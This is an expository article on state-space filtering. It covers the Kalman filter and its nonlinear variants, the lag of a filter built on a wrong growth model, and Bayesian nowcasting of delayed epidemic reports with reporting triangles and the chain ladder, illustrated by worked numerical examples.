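# State-space filtering and the estimation of hidden states from late and distorted observations

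## Hidden states, process models and observation models

State-space filtering is a family of statistical methods for estimating something that changes over time and can't be observed directly. The methods rely on noisy, late or incomplete observations and a model of how those observations arise. Satellite-navigation receivers use them to estimate their position from the arrival times of radio signals. Radar operators use them to track aircraft, and epidemiologists use them to estimate how many people a disease is currently infecting.

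In the epidemic case, a health department wants to know each morning how many infections are happening that day, but nobody has that number. Infected people take days to develop symptoms and longer to see a doctor, whose report then takes time to reach the database, so this morning's reports reflect last week's infections. According to *A renewal-equation approach to estimating Rt and infectious disease case counts*, the latest counts are artificially low because the newest infections have yet to enter the records, so a naive estimate of growth probably understates how serious the outbreak is. Reporting delays vary by disease, and *Nowcast-It* puts them at several days for influenza and Ebola, months for tuberculosis and years for AIDS.

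To estimate today's infections from last week's reports, an analyst needs to know something about the epidemic and the reporting system. Today's infections come from people who caught the disease earlier, so their number can't change arbitrarily. For the reporting system, the analyst needs to know how many cases it misses and how long it takes to report the rest. A state-space model represents each kind of knowledge as a probability distribution, and filtering combines these distributions with the data.

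### The parts of the model

The *hidden state*, written $x_t$, is the value at time $t$ of the quantity that no one observes. It can be a single number or a list of numbers, such as a moving car's position and velocity. The state in the epidemic model of *Bayesian inference for the onset time and epidemiological characteristics* has four numbers: how many people are susceptible, exposed but not yet infectious, infectious, and removed by recovery or death.

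The *process model* is the assumed rule, including randomness, for how the state changes from one period to the next. It is written $p(x_t \mid x_{t-1})$, the probability of each possible state now given the state one period ago. In the four-number epidemic model, new infections depend on a transmission rate, the number of infectious people and the share of the population still susceptible. A random term perturbs the transmission rate. Särkkä and Svensson (2023) point out in *Bayesian Filtering and Smoothing* that most systems modelled this way are not truly random, and that the noise represents whatever the modeller does not know about them.

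The *observation model*, $p(y_t \mid x_t)$, is the assumed probability of each possible observation $y_t$ given the hidden state $x_t$. It represents delay, error and omission. For example, it gives the probability of 40 reports if 500 people caught the disease. The health department has the 40 reports and needs to infer the number of infections, so it uses Bayes' rule to reason in the opposite direction, from evidence to cause.

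Bayes' rule starts from a *prior*, the distribution over states before a given observation comes in, and yields a *posterior*, the distribution afterwards. In a filter the two keep changing places. Today's posterior, once the process model has carried it forward a day, serves as tomorrow's prior. The chain has to begin somewhere, so the modeller also supplies an initial distribution $p(x_0)$. (The vocabulary varies between fields. Särkkä and Svensson write "dynamic model" and "measurement model" for the process and observation models, and mathematicians often call the hidden state the "signal".)

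One such model can give several estimates, depending on which state the analyst wants to estimate and which data are available. Yıldırım (2023), in *Hidden Markov Models and Bayesian Inference*, writes them all as $p(x_k \mid y_{1:n})$, the distribution of the state at time $k$ given every observation from the first to the $n$-th. *Filtering* is the case $k = n$, such as estimating today's infections from all the reports up to today. *Forecasting*, which textbooks usually call prediction, is the case $k > n$, such as estimating next week's infections. *Smoothing* is the case $k < n$, such as estimating the infections of 1 February in March, using a month of later reports. Smoothing uses more evidence than filtering and on average gives a more precise estimate, but that estimate comes too late for decisions that had to be made on 1 February. A *nowcast* estimates a present or very recent quantity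 whose data are still incomplete, so in practice it includes filtering and a little smoothing of the last few days.

### Two assumptions, and the trouble with delay

A state-space model rests on two independence assumptions. Under the first, the next state depends only on the present one:

$$p(x_t \mid x_{0:t-1},\, y_{1:t-1}) = p(x_t \mid x_{t-1})$$

Anyone who knew the present state exactly would learn nothing more about the future from older states or older data. This is the Markov property. Under the second assumption, each observation depends only on the state at its own time:

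$$p(y_t \mid x_{0:t},\, y_{1:t-1}) = p(y_t \mid x_t)$$

So once the state is fixed, the error in one observation carries no information about the error in the next.

Reporting delay looks fatal to the second assumption, since today's reports depend on the infections of several earlier days and hardly at all on today's. The remedy is to widen the state until it contains those earlier days. Suppose that the system records 20 per cent of infections one day later, 50 per cent after two days and 30 per cent after three. Let the state be a list of four numbers: infections today, yesterday, two days ago and three days ago. If the true values are 180, 150, 120 and 100, the expected number of reports today is

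$$0.2 \times 150 + 0.5 \times 120 + 0.3 \times 100 = 120$$

Everything on the left is in the current state, so the second assumption holds again. The first assumption still holds too. To move forward a day, the process model shifts each number one place along, drops the oldest and draws a new value for the new day.

In the example, today's 180 infections have weight zero in the reports because none of them has produced a report yet. The data constrain only the three older numbers, and the filter can estimate today's number from those only through the process model. If the epidemic changed course this morning, say because a city closed its schools, the data cannot yet reflect the change, and the filter will keep extrapolating from the older numbers until the reports do.

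If the state holds exact counts, successive days' reports are not quite independent of each other, because a case that enters the database on Tuesday cannot enter it again on Wednesday. A modeller can deal with this by also keeping the number of still-unreported cases in the state. Alternatively, the state can hold the *expected* number of infections, with the actual counts following a Poisson distribution with that mean, which removes the dependence.

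The same device handles other kinds of awkward observation. A sensor that always reads two degrees high makes similar errors from day to day, which violates the second assumption, but the modeller can add the bias to the state and estimate it along with the temperature. Särkkä and Svensson set exercises that use this approach, including one where the state depends on several of its own past values and another where a sensor's bad readings come in runs, so the state has to include an indicator of whether the sensor is currently producing them. Särkkä (2010), in *Overview of Bayesian Modeling of Time-Varying Systems*, claims that every finite-dimensional Bayesian estimation problem has a state-space form, and adds that finding the form is the hardest part of the work.

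Each component added to the state needs its own process model, and the data must carry enough information to distinguish it from the others. The state also grows with the longest delay the modeller allows for. *Generative Bayesian modeling to nowcast the effective reproduction number* recommends choosing a maximum delay that covers almost the whole delay distribution and ultimately relying on knowledge of the reporting system, particularly early in an outbreak. That might mean including a few weeks of daily values for influenza, but it would mean including years of them for AIDS.

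### Predict and update

A filter keeps only the distribution of the current state and revises it in two steps for each new observation, so the amount of computation per observation stays the same however long the series runs. Applying Bayes' rule to the whole history of states and observations at once would mean recalculating everything whenever a new observation arrived, and the calculation would get longer each time.

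Suppose the filter has already produced $p(x_{t-1} \mid y_{1:t-1})$, the distribution of the previous state given the data up to then. The *predict* step moves it forward. By the ordinary rules of probability, the joint distribution of the old and new states is

$$p(x_t, x_{t-1} \mid y_{1:t-1}) = p(x_t \mid x_{t-1},\, y_{1:t-1})\; p(x_{t-1} \mid y_{1:t-1})$$

The Markov property lets the modeller strike $y_{1:t-1}$ out of the first factor, because old data add nothing once the previous state is known. Integrating over all the values the previous state might have had leaves the distribution of the new state alone:

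$$p(x_t \mid y_{1:t-1}) = \int p(x_t \mid x_{t-1})\; p(x_{t-1} \mid y_{1:t-1})\; dx_{t-1}$$

To predict the probability of $x_t$, we multiply the probability of each value the state could have had yesterday by the chance of moving from that value to $x_t$, then add up the results. This is the Chapman–Kolmogorov equation. The step usually spreads the distribution out, because the process noise adds uncertainty and no new evidence offsets it.

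The *update* step brings in the new observation through Bayes' rule. The second assumption now does the simplifying, because given the current state the new observation owes nothing to the earlier ones:

$$p(x_t \mid y_{1:t}) = \frac{p(y_t \mid x_t)\; p(x_t \mid y_{1:t-1})}{\int p(y_t \mid x_t)\; p(x_t \mid y_{1:t-1})\; dx_t}$$

The numerator multiplies the predicted probability of each state by the probability that this state would have produced the observation. This shifts probability toward states that make the observation more likely. The denominator rescales the result so that the probabilities sum to one. The next predict step starts from the resulting distribution. The filter can discard the old observations because this distribution contains all their information about the present and future. *Dynamical models* derives the recursion in the same order, under the names "time update"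 and "measurement update".

The denominator equals $p(y_t \mid y_{1:t-1})$, the probability that the model gave to the observation before it arrived. A run of very small values is a sign that the model is wrong somewhere. Särkkä and Svensson show that the product of these terms over time measures how well a given set of parameters, such as a noise level or a transmission rate, accounts for the whole series. A filter therefore also lets the modeller estimate parameters with little extra computation.

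### A fault and an alarm

When the state has only two values, the integrals become sums of two terms, and one can do the whole calculation by hand. Suppose a machine is either sound or faulty, and we cannot look inside it. After the last period, the probability of a fault was 0.10. In the process model, a sound machine fails with probability 0.05 in each period, and a faulty machine stays faulty. In the observation model, an alarm goes off with probability 0.8 if the machine is faulty and 0.1 if it is sound.

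Predict first. The machine is faulty now if it was faulty already, or if it was sound and has just failed:

$$0.10 \times 1 + 0.90 \times 0.05 = 0.145$$

When the alarm then sounds, the fault branch has weight $0.145 \times 0.8 = 0.116$ and the no-fault branch has weight $0.855 \times 0.1 = 0.0855$. Their sum, 0.2015, is the model's predicted probability of an alarm, and the new estimate of the probability of a fault is $0.116 / 0.2015$, or about 0.58. If the alarm had stayed silent, the weights would have been $0.145 \times 0.2 = 0.029$ and $0.855 \times 0.9 = 0.7695$, and the estimate would have dropped to about 0.036.

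The probability of a fault after an alarm is 0.58, which is lower than people tend to expect from an alarm that catches four faults in five. It is this low because a sound machine was about six times as likely as a faulty one before the alarm, and sound machines set off alarms too. The estimate also depends heavily on the false-alarm rate. If the analyst assumed a rate of 0.3 instead of 0.1, the same alarm on the same machine would raise the estimate only to 0.31.

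In the second period, the predict step raises the estimate from 0.58 to about 0.60. A second alarm then raises it to 0.92, while silence lowers it to 0.25. Silence also lowers the probability that the machine was already faulty in the *first* period, from 0.58 to a smoothed value of 0.24. This is slightly below the filtered 0.25 for the second period because the fault might have started only then.

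As the silence continues, the estimated probability that the machine has failed settles at about 0.015 rather than falling to zero. At that level, each quiet period lowers the estimate by as much as the chance of a new failure since the previous period raises it.

### Three ways of doing the calculation

The recursion is exact, but its integrals have closed-form solutions only in a few special cases. With a finite set of states, as in the alarm example, the integrals reduce to sums. They can also be solved when the process and observation models are linear and all the noise is Gaussian (follows the bell curve). Every distribution in the recursion is then Gaussian, so a mean and a covariance describe it completely. The *Kalman filter* is the set of formulas that updates those two quantities.

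For most other models the distribution has no compact description. *The Stochastic Filtering Problem* (Crisan, 2014) reports a general consensus that filters with a finite description are the exception. A *particle filter* instead approximates the distribution by simulation. It carries a large number of candidate states, moves each forward at random according to the process model, and weights each by how well it accounts for the new observation. It then resamples, replacing poor candidates with copies of good ones. Using more candidates improves the approximation but requires more computing.

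Epidemiologists who nowcast late reports usually don't use the recursion. A *Bayesian hierarchical nowcast* fits all periods at once to a table of cases by date and reporting delay. *An application of nowcasting methods*, on norovirus in England in the winter of 2023/2024, includes a model of this kind. Its growth rate varies from day to day and serves as the process model, while its delay distribution is part of the observation model. It estimates the delays jointly with the final number of cases. The model generally has to be refitted when new data arrive. This would be too slow for a radar set that takes many readings a second, but a health department that receives one batch of reports a day has time to do it, and in return does not need to know the delays beforehand.

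### Early history

Gauss developed a recursive version of least squares, which revises an estimate as data come in without starting over, but it was ignored for almost 150 years, according to Pollock in *The Kalman Filter Etc*. The modern subject began in the Second World War with Norbert Wiener, whose classified report of early 1942 showed how best to separate a signal from noise. It was published as a book in 1949. Andrei Kolmogorov had independently reached much the same results. Wiener's filter applied only to stationary signals, whose statistical properties stay constant over time. In the late 1950s several people overcame this limit at about the same time. Peter Swerling developed a recursive filter in the United States. In the Soviet Union Ruslan Stratonovich presented the general probabilistic theory in 1958, though the journal that printed it added a footnote calling part of the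 exposition "not wholly convincing", as Crisan recounts. Rudolf Kalman published his solution of the linear problem in 1960, and Kalman and Bucy (1961) extended it to continuous time. Kalman had argued from least squares, but within a few years others noticed that his equations were a special case of the Bayesian recursion. By 1969 a version of the filter was helping to guide the Apollo 11 lunar module down to the moon.

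## The Kalman filter

With a linear model and Gaussian noise, the predict and update steps reduce to a few formulas for a mean and a variance. When the state is a single number, one can do the calculation by hand.

### The equations

The process model is

$$x_t = F x_{t-1} + u + w_t, \qquad w_t \sim N(0, Q)$$

Here $F$ determines how the old state carries over into the new one, $u$ is a known change per period (often zero), and $w_t$ is random noise with mean zero and variance $Q$. The observation model is

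$$y_t = H x_t + v_t, \qquad v_t \sim N(0, R)$$

where $H$ converts the state into the units of the observation and $R$ is the variance of the observation error. The modeller has to supply all of these quantities, along with a mean and variance for the starting state.

Let $m_{t-1}$ and $P_{t-1}$ be the mean and variance of the state after the last observation. The predict step is

$$m_t^- = F m_{t-1} + u, \qquad P_t^- = F P_{t-1} F^\top + Q$$

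The superscript minus marks values computed before the new observation arrives. Multiplying a number by $F$ multiplies its variance by $F^2$, which is why $F$ appears on both sides of $P_{t-1}$ (for matrices, the second $F$ is transposed). The process noise then adds its own variance.

The update step starts from the *innovation*, the difference between the observation and what the filter predicted it would be:

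$$e_t = y_t - H m_t^-, \qquad S_t = H P_t^- H^\top + R$$

$S_t$ is the variance that the model assigns to the innovation. The *Kalman gain* $K_t$ then determines how far the innovation moves the estimate:

$$K_t = P_t^- H^\top S_t^{-1}, \qquad m_t = m_t^- + K_t e_t, \qquad P_t = (I - K_t H) P_t^-$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix, or simply 1 if the state is a single number.

In the reporting-delay example of the previous section, the state lists infections from today back to three days ago, and $H$ is the row $(0,\ 0.2,\ 0.5,\ 0.3)$. Today's infections have zero weight in $H$, but a report that differs from its prediction still changes the estimate for today through $P_t^-$. When the state is a list, $P_t^-$ is a matrix that holds the covariances between components as well as their variances. If the process model ties today's infections to yesterday's, and yesterday's were higher than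 predicted, today's probably are too. The gain has one entry per component, so each component moves by its own multiple of the innovation.

### The gain as a weight

For a single number that we observe directly, $H = 1$ and the gain simplifies to

$$K_t = \frac{P_t^-}{P_t^- + R}$$

The gain is the prediction's share of the total variance. When the prediction is much less certain than the observation, the gain is close to 1 and the new estimate lands near the observation. When the observation is much noisier, the gain is close to 0 and the new estimate stays near the prediction.

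Suppose the last estimate was 10 with variance 4, the state grows by a known 1 per period, and $Q = 1$. The prediction is 11, with variance $4 + 1 = 5$. An observation of 14 then arrives, with error variance $R = 5$. The innovation is 3 and the gain is $5/(5+5) = 0.5$, so the new estimate is

$$11 + 0.5 \times 3 = 12.5$$

with variance $(1 - 0.5) \times 5 = 2.5$. The prediction and the observation were equally uncertain, so the estimate falls halfway between them, and it's more certain than either. A worse instrument with $R = 20$ would have had a gain of 0.2 and moved the estimate only to 11.6, while one with $R = 1$ would have moved it to 13.5.

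The gain also corrects bad starting guesses, as long as the modeller assigns them a large uncertainty. *Adding process noise*, a chapter of an online tutorial on the filter, estimates the temperature of a tank of liquid at about 50 °C. The filter starts from a guess of 60 °C with a standard deviation of 100 degrees, and the thermometer's error has a standard deviation of 0.1 degrees. The first gain is 0.999999, so the first reading replaces the guess almost completely. By the tenth reading, the gain has dropped to about 0.13 and the estimate is 49.999 °C, against a true value of 49.997 °C.

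### What the filter is optimal for

In 1960 Kalman used a geometric argument to prove that this recursion minimises the mean squared error of the estimate. The best linear combination of the observations is the one whose error is uncorrelated with every observation, since one could use any remaining correlation to improve the estimate.

The proof requires a linear model with known $F$, $H$, $Q$ and $R$. The noise terms must have mean zero and finite variance, and must be uncorrelated over time, with each other and with the error in the starting estimate. The noise need not be Gaussian. Uhlmann and Julier (2022), in *Gaussianity and the Kalman Filter*, collect a dozen passages from the technical literature that suggest it must be, and complain that this misconception has led people to choose cruder methods over the filter.

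With Gaussian noise, the Kalman filter is the best estimator of any kind. Without it, the filter is only the best *linear* estimator, and a nonlinear one may be more accurate. For example, a sensor may usually be accurate but occasionally give a wild reading. The Kalman gain doesn't depend on the size of the innovation, so the filter gives a wild reading the same weight as a good one. A nonlinear method could give less weight to innovations that are too large to be believable.

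If the noise is Gaussian, the mean and variance also specify the whole distribution. Uhlmann and Julier give the example of finding the probability that an estimated position is within one metre of the true one, which can't be calculated from the mean squared error alone. With a Gaussian distribution, the true value is more than two standard deviations from the estimate about 5 per cent of the time, but if we know only the variance, we can guarantee only that this happens at most 25 per cent of the time.

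In 1964 Ho and Lee derived the filter again from Bayes' rule. Their derivation gives the full distribution of the state but, as Uhlmann and Julier point out, requires exact knowledge of the noise, which nobody has for a real sensor. With the least-squares derivation, a modeller who is unsure of a noise variance can overstate it. The filter's stated variance is then an upper bound on the expected squared error, provided the rest of the model is right.

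### Filtering a growing quantity

Early in an epidemic, cases tend to grow by a roughly constant percentage each day. The Kalman filter can handle this if the state is the logarithm of the number of cases, because steady exponential growth is a straight line on a logarithmic scale. With logarithms to base 2, one unit is a doubling, and the worked step above describes a quantity that doubles every period. (Its observations are very noisy, with a standard deviation of more than two doublings, which keeps the arithmetic simple.)

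If we continue that example, the gain falls from 0.50 to 0.41, then 0.38, then 0.37, and soon stops changing. Each period the process noise adds as much variance as the observation removes. Setting the predicted variance equal to its own value one period later gives

$$P^- = \frac{P^- R}{P^- + R} + Q \quad\Longrightarrow\quad P^- = \frac{Q + \sqrt{Q^2 + 4QR}}{2}$$

For $Q = 1$ and $R = 5$ this is about 2.79. The steady gain is $2.79/7.79$, or about 0.36, and the variance after each update is about 1.79. From then on the estimate is a weighted average of past observations, each moved forward by the assumed growth. The latest has a weight of 0.36, the one before it 0.23, and the one before that 0.15.

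$Q$ determines how quickly these weights fade. *Is the sample mean a Kalman filter in disguise?* (Sabatini, 2026) starts from the case $Q = 0$, in which the hidden quantity is constant and the filter reproduces the ordinary average of the readings. The weight of each new reading is then one over the number of readings so far, so it shrinks toward zero. A larger $Q$ makes the filter respond sooner to both real changes and noise.

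### When the assumed growth is wrong

Now suppose the quantity really grows by $1 + d$ per period, while the process model still assumes growth of 1. Let $b$ be the average amount by which the filtered estimate falls short. In the next predict step the shortfall increases to $b + d$, because the model leaves out the extra growth. The update then removes a fraction $K$ of it. The shortfall stops changing when

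$$b = (1 - K)(b + d) \quad\Longrightarrow\quad b = \frac{1 - K}{K}\, d \approx 1.79\, d$$

So the estimate settles about $1.79\,d$ below the truth. Most of this gap appears within five periods, and more data doesn't close it. If the quantity gains 1.5 doublings per period instead of 1, the estimate ends up about 0.9 doublings too low, or a little over half the true number.

The stated variance remains 1.79 throughout. (It has the same digits as the lag only because we chose $Q = 1$.) The equations for $P_t^-$, $K_t$ and $P_t$ contain $F$, $H$, $Q$ and $R$ but no observations, so no series of errors, however long, can widen the filter's error bars. For the same reason, an engineer can compute the whole sequence of variances before switching the sensor on, which helps in deciding how good a sensor to buy.

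The actual mean squared error is the stated variance plus the square of the lag, or $1.79 + (1.79\,d)^2$. For $d = 1$ this is exactly 5, the error variance of a single observation, so the latest observation alone is as accurate as the filter's estimate. For any larger $d$ it is more accurate.

The same tutorial shows this in its second tank, where a heater raises the temperature by half a degree between readings, although the process model is for a constant temperature. $Q$ is 0.0001 and $R$ is 0.01. After ten readings, the estimate is 52.9 °C and the true temperature is 55.0 °C. The filter's calculated standard deviation is about 0.04 degrees, so the error is more than fifty times as large. With these settings, the lag levels off at about 4.8 degrees.

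Engineers working on spacecraft navigation and missiles studied such failures early on. *Modeling Errors in Kalman Filters*, a technical report from the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, compares a filter's computed variance with its actual variance and with the variance of a correct filter. In one of its examples, the filter estimates a spacecraft's speed from range data. Price (1968), in *An analysis of the divergence problem in the Kalman filter*, derived a recursion for the actual error covariance of a filter built on the wrong model, and linked whether that covariance stays bounded to whether the recursion is stable. In our example, the update multiplies any existing shortfall by 0.64, which is why the lag levels off.

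If the modeller had set $Q = 0$, the gain would have kept shrinking and the lag would have grown without limit. Fitzgerald (1971), in *Divergence of the Kalman filter*, showed that errors can become unbounded in this way, and that assuming more process noise prevents this only in some cases. It does so in the case just described, but it wouldn't if the growth rate itself kept rising, because $d$ would then increase every period and, for any fixed $Q$, so would the lag.

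### Putting the growth rate into the state

Raising $Q$ reduces the lag. In the tutorial's heated-tank example, raising it from 0.0001 to 0.15 makes the gain settle at 0.94. The lag almost disappears, but so does the filtering, since each estimate is now little more than the latest thermometer reading. The tutorial recommends a better process model wherever the modeller can write one down.

For a growing quantity, that means estimating the growth rate instead of assuming it. The state becomes a list of two numbers, the level $x_t$ and the growth per period $g_t$:

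$$x_t = x_{t-1} + g_{t-1} + w_t, \qquad g_t = g_{t-1} + z_t$$

The second noise term, $z_t$, lets the growth rate drift. Only the level produces observations, so the filter infers growth from the innovations. If observations repeatedly exceed the predictions, the covariance between level and growth makes the update raise both.

Let $z_t$ have variance 0.1, with $Q = 1$ for the level and $R = 5$ as before. The steady gain is then 0.5 for the level and 0.1 for the growth rate. An observation that is 3 above the prediction raises the estimated level by 1.5 and the estimated growth by 0.3 per period. The growth estimate keeps rising as long as the innovations average more than zero, so it can settle only at the true growth rate, and the lag then disappears.

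The table compares the three filters when true growth is constant and differs from the assumed value by $d$. The last column gives the actual variance of the estimate around its average error.

| Filter | Gain for the level | Lasting lag | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth assumed, $Q = 1$ | 0.36 | $1.79\,d$ | 1.79 |
| Growth assumed, $Q = 5$ | 0.62 | $0.62\,d$ | 2.41 |
| Growth estimated | 0.50 | none | 2.24 |

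Estimating the growth rate makes the variance about a quarter larger than in the first filter. If the assumed growth rate was right, the extra variance brings no benefit. The two filters have the same mean squared error when $d$ is about 0.37 per period, and the filter with the larger state does better when $d$ is above that. In this example, it also does better than raising $Q$ to 5, for any value of $d$.

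If the growth rate itself rises by $a$ each period, the larger filter lags again, and its estimates of both the level and the growth rate settle $5a$ too low. The tutorial describes the same problem for an accelerating aircraft, where a tracker that assumed constant velocity fell behind until its designers added acceleration to the state. A modeller can keep adding components, but each one makes the estimate noisier, and at some point the modeller has to accept an assumption about how the quantity changes.

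### Nonlinear variants

Taking logarithms made exponential growth linear, but many models cannot be made linear this way. The four-number epidemic model multiplies the infectious and susceptible components of the state. A radar measures distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared coordinates. A Gaussian passed through a nonlinear function is no longer Gaussian, and the Kalman equations no longer give its exact mean and variance. Three common variants of the filter approximate the mean and variance in different ways. To compare these variants, suppose the state is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and we observe its exponential, $e^x$. The true mean of $e^x$ is about 1.65.

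The *extended Kalman filter* approximates the function by its tangent at the current estimate and then applies the ordinary equations. Stanley Schmidt at NASA's Ames Research Center developed it to estimate spacecraft trajectories in the Apollo programme. It works well when the curve is nearly straight over the range of uncertainty. In our example the curve bends too much, and the tangent at 0 gives a predicted mean of 1.00, far below 1.65. Because the filter takes each tangent at its current estimate, an error in one period can also make the approximation worse in the next.

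The *unscented Kalman filter* keeps the exact function and approximates the distribution. It chooses a few weighted points whose mean and variance match the distribution's, passes each through the function, and fits a new mean and variance to the results. In our example, a standard choice is the three points 0, 1.73 and −1.73, with weights of 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. They give a predicted mean of 1.64, which is almost exactly right. The method needs no derivatives, and for a state with $n$ components it typically needs $2n + 1$ points. It still summarises the result with one mean and one covariance, so it can't represent a distribution with two peaks.

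The *ensemble Kalman filter* approximates the covariance and is used mainly when the state is too large for the other methods. A weather model may have millions of components, and for one million the covariance matrix would have a trillion entries. The ensemble filter instead runs perhaps a hundred randomly perturbed copies of the model, estimates the covariances it needs from their spread, and applies a Kalman update to each copy. With so few copies, chance correlations appear between unrelated places, and an observation in one would wrongly change the estimate in the other. Forecasters therefore usually suppress the correlations between distant locations.

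### A Kalman filter inside a hierarchical model

So far the modeller has supplied $F$, $Q$ and $R$. In many applications these are unknown and vary between the subjects of a study. Psychologists, for example, ask people to rate their mood several times a day. Each person's hidden mood fluctuates, and people differ in how long a mood lasts and how noisy their ratings are. A *Bayesian hierarchical model* treats each person's parameters as draws from a population distribution, and estimates the parameters and the distribution together.

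The usual way to fit such a model is Markov chain Monte Carlo, which explores the possible values by a long random walk. If the walk has to cover the hidden mood of every person at every moment as well as the parameters, it has a huge number of values to explore. Sørensen (2026), in *Efficient Bayesian Estimation of Dynamic Structural Equation Models via State Space Marginalization*, removes the hidden moods from the walk. For any proposed set of parameters, a Kalman filter runs through each person's ratings and computes how probable they are, with the hidden moods averaged out exactly. For a single series of ratings, the logarithm of that probability is

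$$\log p(y_{1:T}) = -\frac{1}{2} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \left( \log 2\pi S_t + \frac{e_t^2}{S_t} \right)$$

which uses only the innovations and their variances. The random walk then accepts or rejects the parameters on the basis of this number and the prior. Once it has finished, a smoother can recover the moods.

These models allow a rating to depend on moods and ratings from several periods earlier, so Sørensen had to show that they fit the linear Gaussian form. The proof adds the earlier values to the state, as in the reporting-delay example. The method also depends on a sampler that can change all the parameters at once. Gibbs sampling, the older standard, changes them in blocks and would require rerunning the filter for every block.

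One test used real data from 125 students who had rated eight feelings six times a day for 40 days. The model had two hidden moods, one positive and one negative, which meant about 60,000 hidden values. With the Kalman filter, the sampler explored roughly 2,000 parameters instead. It ran for 22 hours and yielded the equivalent of 492 independent draws for the worst-estimated population parameter, while Gibbs sampling ran for 87 hours and yielded about 9. Per unit of time, sampling with the filter was 217 times as efficient as Gibbs sampling. It was also 284 times as efficient as the same modern sampler without the filter, so the improvement did not come from the sampler alone.

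This is probably partly because 28 per cent of the ratings were missing. A Kalman filter handles a missing observation by skipping the update step and carrying the prediction forward, whereas the Gibbs sampler had to draw 67,440 missing answers in every round. In simulations with complete data, the advantage over Gibbs sampling was smaller, between 1.6 and 61 times. It tended to be largest when each hidden quantity had only one noisy indicator. Neighbouring hidden values then depend heavily on each other, so a sampler that changes them one at a time moves slowly.

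These ratios are somewhat uncertain. Sørensen wrote his own version of the Gibbs sampler because he had no licence for the commercial program, and he treats the simulated gains as upper bounds on the improvement over that program. On the student data, neither competing method had converged, so their efficiency is hard to measure. The model also fits those data imperfectly, since 25 to 34 per cent of the answers about negative feelings were exactly zero, which a Gaussian can't reproduce. This doesn't affect the speed comparison, because all three methods fitted the same model, but it makes the psychological estimates rough.

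The parameters can enter the model in any nonlinear way, because they are fixed while the filter runs. But given the parameters, the model has to be linear in the hidden states and Gaussian, which rules out nonlinear interactions between two hidden moods. Yes-or-no answers and other categorical data require either sampling a large number of values again or using an approximation.

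## Bayesian nowcasts of late reports

A Kalman filter needs an observation model in advance. Health departments that receive late reports seldom have one, because delays depend on weekends, staffing and laboratory procedures, which can all change during an outbreak. Their data are also counts, which are often small and don't follow a bell curve. So epidemiologists usually estimate the delays and the course of the outbreak together, from a table that sorts cases by when they occurred and how long they took to be reported.

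### The reporting triangle

Suppose 100, 200, 400 and 800 events occur on four successive days. A quarter of each day's events enter the records that day, and another quarter on each of the next three days. At the end of day four, the health department has the following counts (it can't see the last column).

| Day of event | Same day | 1 day later | 2 days later | 3 days later | Reported so far | True total |
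|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 50 | 50 | 50 | – | 150 | 200 |
| 3 | 100 | 100 | – | – | 200 | 400 |
| 4 | 200 | – | – | – | 200 | 800 |

This is a *reporting triangle*, a table of events by date of occurrence and length of delay, with the latest cells still empty. The 850 events that belong in the empty cells have happened, but nobody has reported them yet. Statisticians call their absence from the data *right truncation*. An official who looks only at the totals so far sees 100, 150, 200 and 200, so an outbreak that is doubling every day seems to have levelled off.

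Hawryluk, Hoeltgebaum and colleagues (2021), in *Gaussian Process Nowcasting*, used COVID-19 deaths in Brazil to estimate the reproduction number, the average number of people each infected person goes on to infect. The records available on 23 November 2020 gave a value below one, which implied that the epidemic was shrinking. Records from the following February, which included the deaths reported late, showed that the epidemic had been growing.

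Insurers have the same problem with damage that has occurred but has not yet been claimed for. One of their standard methods, the chain ladder, is an ancestor of several current epidemic nowcasts, including the one in *A modelling approach for correcting reporting delays in disease surveillance data* (Bastos, Economou and colleagues, 2018).

### Why recent delays look too short

To fill the empty cells, an analyst needs to know how long reports take to arrive. Estimating this from only the reports received so far makes the delays look too short. In the table, 375 of the 650 reports (58 per cent) arrived on the day of the event, but the true figure is 25 per cent. The difference arises because the latest days have the most events, and only their fastest reports have had time to arrive.

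An analyst who treated 58 per cent as the true same-day share would divide day four's 200 reports by 0.58 and estimate about 347 events instead of 800. The same mistake on the other days would give a corrected series of 100, 156, 236 and 347, so the outbreak would appear to grow by about 50 per cent a day instead of 100. The error depends on the course of the outbreak. If events had halved each day from 800 to 100, the same-day share of the reports in hand would have been 31 per cent, much closer to the true share.

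The chain ladder avoids this by comparing only days that have had equal time to report. Days one to three have all had at least one extra day, and over that day their combined reports rose from 175 to 350, a factor of 2. Days one and two have had a second extra day, which raised their reports from 150 to 225, a factor of 1.5. Day one alone has had a third, and went from 75 to 100, a factor of 4/3. Day four still has all three steps ahead of it, so the estimate is

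$$200 \times 2 \times 1.5 \times \tfrac{4}{3} = 800$$

Overton, Abbott and colleagues (2023) made the same correction with probabilities in *Nowcasting the 2022 mpox outbreak in England*. To estimate delays, they divided the probability of each observed delay by the probability of any delay short enough to have shown up by now. For a same-day report from day three, this is 0.25/0.5 = 0.5. For a same-day report from day four, it is 0.25/0.25 = 1, and it would be 1 whatever the true delays were. The 200 reports from day four therefore provide no information about delays, although they make up nearly a third of the data.

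In *Generative Bayesian modeling to nowcast the effective reproduction number*, Lison and colleagues used simulated outbreaks to measure the error caused by reading reporting delays directly from the records. In a young, fast-growing outbreak, this method made their estimates of the reproduction number far too low. The error was smaller in a second wave, when the records already contained many old cases with complete delays.

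### The model, layer by layer

The chain-ladder arithmetic above gives one number per day with no error bars, and it works only if delays stay the same. A Bayesian hierarchical nowcast replaces it with a probability model for every cell. Let $n_{t,d}$ be the number of events that occurred on day $t$ and entered the records $d$ days later. The simplest version is

$$n_{t,d} \sim \text{Poisson}(\lambda_t\, p_{t,d})$$

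where $\lambda_t$ is the expected number of events on day $t$ and $p_{t,d}$ is the probability that an event from that day takes $d$ days to report. In the example, day four has $\lambda_4 = 800$ and $p_{4,0} = 0.25$, so the expected count in its first cell is 200. When fitting the model, the analyst multiplies together the probabilities of the filled cells only. The model thus treats an empty cell as missing rather than as zero, which is how it deals with right truncation.

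A Poisson count has a variance equal to its mean, so a cell with an expected count of 200 has a standard deviation of about 14. Real counts usually vary more, for example when an office processes its backlog all at once. Most nowcasters therefore use a negative binomial distribution, whose variance is $\mu + \mu^2/\phi$ for a cell with mean $\mu$. A smaller $\phi$ gives a larger variance. With $\phi = 10$, the same cell has a standard deviation of about 65.

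The process model describes how the expected number of events changes from day to day. A common choice is a random walk on the logarithm:

$$\log \lambda_t \sim N(\log \lambda_{t-1},\ \sigma^2)$$

On this scale, $\sigma$ is roughly the typical proportional daily change. The walk has no preferred direction, so the best prediction for today is yesterday's level. An alternative is a spline, a smooth curve made of joined pieces. The splines that Overton and colleagues used continue the recent exponential trend unless the incomplete data for the last few days indicate otherwise.

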